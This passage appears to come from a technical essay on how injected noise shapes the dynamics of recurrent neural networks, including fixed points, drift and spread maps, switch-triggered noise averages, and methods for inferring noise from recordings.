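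| Keep the noise's average effect but remove its fluctuations | Irregular switching stays absent | The samples stay absent | Performance returns | Little changes |

### Running the tests

Removing the injected noise is mainly a test for chaos, because the activity settles under each of the other explanations. Running the network without this noise from many starting hidden states can also show whether it has separate wells or a single fixed point. If the network chooses its outputs at random, that randomness should stay on during the test, so that only the injected noise changes.

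Varying the noise level and plotting the logarithm of the switching rate against the inverse of the noise variance helps tell the explanations apart. Hopping over a barrier of fixed height gives a falling straight line, and a ReLU network without biases gives a horizontal one. Varying the noise level cannot separate the two main effects of noise, because more noise both raises the average activity of units near their threshold and enlarges the fluctuations.

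Replaying identical noise is informative only if the runs start from different hidden states, which those of Torre and colleagues did not. Suppose two runs start a distance of 1 apart and the gap shrinks by 5% per step. After 100 steps the gap is about 0.006, and both runs switch together because the noise alone now determines the timing. In a chaotic network, the gap grows until the runs are unrelated. Kick zones can also widen a gap for a few steps, and two runs can sit in different wells for a long time before they meet. The average growth rate of a very small gap, measured over a long noisy run, is therefore more reliable than a comparison of a single pair of runs.

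One test keeps the noise in a few chosen directions and removes it from the rest. The control keeps noise in the same number of random directions, with the same total variance. The HMM-trained networks with a single noise input do not provide this test, because they learned to work with that one input from the start. The result could still be ambiguous, because units that lose their noise may also lose average activity, which could itself stop the switching.

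An ablation test could compare the suspected units with 99 control sets of units that have similar average activity and outgoing weights. If the suspected units have no special role, there is a 1% chance that silencing them does more damage than silencing every one of the control sets. This holds only if the experimenter chose the suspected units before seeing any ablation results. As with the kick circuit, holding each unit at its average activity for the current cluster is better than setting it to zero.

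### What a fixed-point search can miss

Noise can create stable states that Sussillo and Barak's search for fixed and slow points cannot find. One example is a network of two ReLU units that inhibit each other with a weight of −6. At each step, each unit keeps 99% of its activity and adds 1% of its ReLU's output. Without noise, both activities fade to zero from any starting point, and zero is the only fixed point.

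Now add pre-activation noise with a standard deviation of 1. Using the formula for the average output of a noisy ReLU unit, and treating the signal from the other unit as steady, the average update has three resting points:

- the first unit at about 0.39 and the second at about 0.003, which is stable;
- the reverse, also stable;
- both units at about 0.13, which is unstable.

Noise raises the activity of both units, and whichever becomes more active suppresses the other. The noisy network therefore has two persistent states, although the noise-free network's only persistent state is silence. A search for slow points also misses these two states, because the noise-free network's speed keeps falling until it reaches zero.

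A more thorough search for fixed points would not help, because even a search guaranteed to find them all covers only the network without noise. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) gives such a method for certain ReLU networks. Sixty ReLU units can be on or off in about 10¹⁸ combinations, but if the recurrent weights confine the activity to a plane, at most 1,831 of these can occur there, and one can solve for a possible fixed point in each. In one such network, the method found all 17 fixed points, while an approximate search with the same amount of computation generally missed some.

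The search by Eckstein and Srinivasan, which averages the noise into the update, would find all three points in the two-unit example. But it returns only isolated points, so it would miss a loop with no resting points along it.

### Mapping the average motion and its spread

A fuller description gives the average step and its variability at each hidden state:

drift(h) = average of h(t+1) − h(t), over runs with h(t) = h

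spread(h) = covariance of h(t+1) − h(t), over the same runs

Restarting the network many times from h with fresh noise gives estimates of the drift and spread there. The drift shows whether a cluster is a well or part of a loop, as described earlier for hopping and cycling. The spread shows where and in which directions the noise has the most effect.

Measuring a small drift takes many restarts. If each step averages 0.01 with a random spread of 0.3, then 3,600 restarts reduce the standard error to 0.005, half the size of the drift. For ReLU units with Gaussian pre-activation noise, the formula for the average output gives the drift exactly, so no restarts are needed.

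A map drawn on two axes can mislead, because two hidden states may share a position in the plane of the orbit while the kick neurons are near their threshold in one and far below it in the other. Comparing the drift at several such states would test whether the map is reliable.

For a Langevin sampler with small steps, the drift equals half the spread times the slope of the log probability. If the probability is estimated from how often the network visits each state, passing this test in one dimension is weak evidence for sampling, because almost any process with small steps and stable statistics passes. In more dimensions, a failure indicates circulation, which good samplers can also have. Testing the sampling explanation therefore requires comparing the network's distribution with the one the task requires, as well as mapping the drift and spread.

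### Averaging the noise before each switch

The drift map does not identify which random numbers start a switch. For that, one can record the injected noise x, find all the switches from cluster A to cluster B, and average the noise that came before them:

A(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ x(Tᵢ − k)

Here n is the number of switches, Tᵢ is the last step before switch i, and k is the number of steps before Tᵢ. Neuroscientists use the same calculation, called the spike-triggered average, to find the stimulus that makes a neuron fire. If the noise has no influence on switching, every entry of A(k) is close to zero, with a standard error of 1/√n for noise of variance 1. Switches from B to A are averaged separately, because the two directions may cancel if combined.

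Multiplying A(k) by the input weights U gives the average push each unit received k steps before the switch. In the circuit Torre and colleagues propose, the noise-integrating populations should have received a weak push in a consistent direction over many steps. The kick neurons should show an additional push in the last step or two. If only the late push appears, the populations are not accumulating noise the way the researchers infer from the weights.

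A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a population keeps 95% of its accumulated noise at each step, and a switch happens when the total reaches two standard deviations. Ignoring the condition that the total had not reached this level before, the average noise along the population's input direction is

0.62 × 0.95ᵏ

which is 0.62 just before the switch and 0.22 twenty steps earlier. If 100 noise inputs share this equally, each has an average of only 0.062. With 1,000 switches the standard error is 0.032, so a single input is barely distinguishable from chance, but the combined signal is almost 20 times its standard error. To avoid fitting chance patterns, one can choose the direction from half of the switches and measure the signal in the other half. For the two-state HMM, 1,000 switches from A to B take about 40,000 steps.

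If a switch is defined as the moment when a different logit becomes the largest, the average may include noise that briefly disturbed the logits without moving the hidden state to another cluster. Requiring the state to stay in the new cluster for several steps avoids this, but selects for noise that kept it there. The noise after Tᵢ then no longer averages to zero, so it cannot serve as a control.

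The average also misses triggers that work in either direction, because the large positive and large negative numbers that start the same switch cancel out. Detecting these triggers requires comparing the covariance of the noise before switches with its ordinary covariance.

Torre and colleagues did not calculate a switch-triggered average, although they control the noise in their simulations and could record it. The average would only show that a noise pattern is correlated with switches. To test whether the pattern causes them, one could add a small copy of it to fresh noise while the hidden state is in cluster A, and compare the waiting times with those after an equally large perturbation in a random direction.

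### Replacing the noise with its average effect

Changing the noise level changes both a unit's average output and how much that output fluctuates. The most decisive test would separate these two effects. The earlier unit, with an average input of −1 and noise of standard deviation 2, has an average output of 0.40. Replacing the noise with a constant 1.40 added to the input keeps the average output at 0.40 but removes the fluctuations.

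If replacing the noise with such constants restores a network's performance, the noise was only setting the level of activity. If the level returns but the switching does not, the fluctuations matter. Nobody appears to have run this test on a trained recurrent network, so what follows is a proposal. Eckstein and Srinivasan's calculation comes closest, but they did not run the network with the averaged noise in place of the real noise.

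A constant has a weakness, because it matches the noise only at one input:

| Average input | Average output with noise (s = 2) | Output with a constant of 1.40 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.06 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.17 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 2.40 |

When a noisy unit's input is near −1, a small change in the input changes its average output by 31% as much. If a constant replaces the noise, the output changes by the full amount. If the unit also excites itself with a weight of 2, a deviation shrinks to 62% of its size at each step with the noise, but doubles with the constant. The constant can therefore destabilise a network even if it reproduces the network's average activity perfectly. In an HMM-trained network, it also suits only one cluster at a time, because a kick neuron's average input differs greatly between clusters.

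Replacing each unit's ReLU with its average over the noise, as proposed earlier for the function networks, solves both problems because the averaged function has the right value and slope at every input.

This replacement can also be gradual. Gaussian noise of standard deviation s is the sum of two independent parts, with standard deviations r and √(s² − r²). One can inject the first part as real noise and average the ReLU over the second. With s = 2 and r = 1, the averaged part has a standard deviation of 1.73. Varying r between 0 and s then changes the spread of the next step from any given hidden state but not its average (the drift map), whereas an ordinary noise sweep changes both.

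At r = 0, a function network should keep its accuracy. For an HMM-trained network there are several possible results:

- The hidden state settles. The fluctuations are then necessary for switching.
- It moves around the loop at regular intervals. The average effect of the noise then sustains the loop, and the fluctuations only make the timing irregular.
- It switches irregularly. The averaged network is then probably chaotic.

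A failure at r = 0 is harder to interpret if the network also leaves its usual range of hidden states. With noise on, units receive fluctuations through the recurrent connections as well as directly, and both raise the average activity of units near threshold. Averaging only the injected noise omits the recurrent contribution. To correct for this, one can compare each unit's average activity before and after the replacement and add a small constant where they differ.

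The test says little about post-activation noise, because that noise does not pass through the unit's own nonlinearity and there is nothing to average.

### When only recordings are available

All these tests assume that the experimenter controls the noise. In brain recordings, the noise within the dynamics is unknown, and the measurements add more noise. The two can be separated because noise within the dynamics affects later states, whereas measurement noise, in the simplest case, affects only one reading.

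Suppose a hidden variable keeps 90% of its value at each step and has a variance of 1, and independent measurement noise adds a variance of 0.5. The readings then have a variance of 1.5, and their covariance is 0.90 one step apart and 0.81 two steps apart. The ratio of the covariances, 0.81/0.90, gives the fraction kept, 0.90. Dividing the one-step covariance by this fraction gives the hidden variance of 1, which leaves 0.5 for the measurement noise. If the hidden variable kept nothing from one step to the next, both covariances would be zero and no amount of data could separate the two sources. The method would also fail if the measurement noise drifted slowly, because the noise would look like a hidden variable with memory.

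Pals and colleagues do the same for nonlinear recurrent networks, with separate terms for noise in the dynamics and noise in the measurements. They use sequential Monte Carlo, which tracks many guesses about the hidden state. At each step the method moves every guess forward with random noise, weights it by how well it explains the data, and tends to copy good guesses and drop poor ones. Training adjusts the network and both noise levels to make the recorded data more probable.

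To check the method, the researchers fitted new networks to data generated by networks with known noise. In one test, the data came from a 20-unit network that produced oscillations, with noise in both the dynamics and the measurements. The fitted network recovered the oscillation and the amount of noise in the dynamics. The researchers repeated this at three noise levels, with five fitted networks for each setting, and recovered the right level only when they used enough guesses. Moving the guesses forward without using the current data was less reliable, even with 64 guesses. The fitting procedure can therefore give the wrong noise level even when the model is correct.

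With real data, the estimate also depends on what the model leaves out. Pals and colleagues fitted a minute of EEG recordings with three hidden dimensions, while an earlier noise-free method used 16 for similar accuracy. They suggest that simple dynamics with random transitions explain these data better than complex deterministic chaos. But the noise fitted in a small model can also include signals from unrecorded brain areas. Their method also assumes that noise acts only in directions the recurrent weights can reach, so it could misplace noise that enters in other directions.

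Sip, Breyton and colleagues (2025), in *Double projection for reconstructing dynamical systems*, show how easily chaos in a fitted model can stand in for noise in the data. Their method estimates both the hidden states and the noise from the data, and they compared it with a noise-free version of the same model. In one dataset, noise drove a variable back and forth between two wells. The noisy model learned two stable fixed points with random switches between them. The noise-free model used chaos to reproduce the two-peaked distribution, though less accurately.

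The opposite error occurred with another dataset, for which the researchers recorded only one variable of a large, chaotic recurrent network. The best noisy model represented this variable as fluctuating randomly around a single fixed point, although the network was deterministic. This may be the most useful description when only one variable is observed, but it is not the mechanism that produced the data.

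During training, the method resets the model to the estimated state at regular intervals, and the length of the interval can determine whether the model learns chaotic dynamics or relies on noise. In the two-well data, models reset at least every 40 steps contained chaotic attractors and made little use of noise, while those with longer intervals learned the two fixed points and relied on noise. This may be because each reset supplies a state that already reflects the random pushes, so a model that is reset often has less need to infer the noise.

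Sip and colleagues considered automatically setting the interval to log 2 divided by the model's largest Lyapunov exponent. For most of their six datasets, this rule had two self-consistent solutions, one chaotic and one driven by noise, so it might not lead to the better one. They recommend trying a range of intervals and comparing the results. For the two-well data, the best model was in the noise-driven range.

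HMM-trained networks would be a good test for such methods because their injected noise is known. One could give the fitting method the activity of only some units, then compare the noise it estimates with the recorded random numbers. If the estimate is wrong, there is little reason to trust the method on brain recordings.

### What would verify an explanation

A good account of switching should predict new switches. The experimenter can fit a rule, such as a threshold on a weighted sum of past noise, to some runs and use it to predict when the network will switch in runs with different noise. The rule's accuracy should be compared with chance. For the two-state HMM, a five-step window contains at least one switch 23% of the time by chance, so a rule that places 30% of its predictions within two steps of a real switch is only slightly better than chance. The rule should also work at noise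 levels that weren't used to fit it.

The mechanism should recur in networks trained from different random seeds. Eckstein and Srinivasan show closely similar noise-preference curves from four training runs on the function task. Torre and colleagues examined the kick circuit in only one network per HMM. Even if three out of three networks shared a mechanism, the proportion of all such networks that have it could be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten out of ten would raise that limit to 74%. Networks can solve a task in the same way with different weights, so the comparison should cover responses to the tests as well as the pattern of weights.

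A stricter test is to rebuild the mechanism in a new network. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* gives one recipe for building a network with a chosen drift and spread. For a plane of activity and two noise sources, a 128-unit network has only 646 adjustable numbers. If a network built from the measured drift map reproduces the original's dwell times, the map contains what matters for switching. The recipe requires noise of the same size everywhere, so it would fail if the spread differs much between clusters and transitions. The recipe can also produce networks with known mechanisms, some with plain wells and some with rotation, for trying out the whole set of tests first.

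A small hand-made network would test the kick circuit itself. It could start from the two-variable model given earlier, where p is the difference between the populations and k is the difference between the kick triplets. With a = 0.95, b = −0.1, c = 0.2 and e = 0.8, a deviation shrinks by about 12% per step and turns through a full circle in 46 steps. Noise keeps this model circling, on average in one direction, and without noise it settles at zero. But the model is linear, so it has no clusters where the state lingers. Giving the kick neurons their thresholds should create the clusters and bring the chance of switching close to a constant 5% per step. If it doesn't, the proposed circuit lacks something the trained network has.
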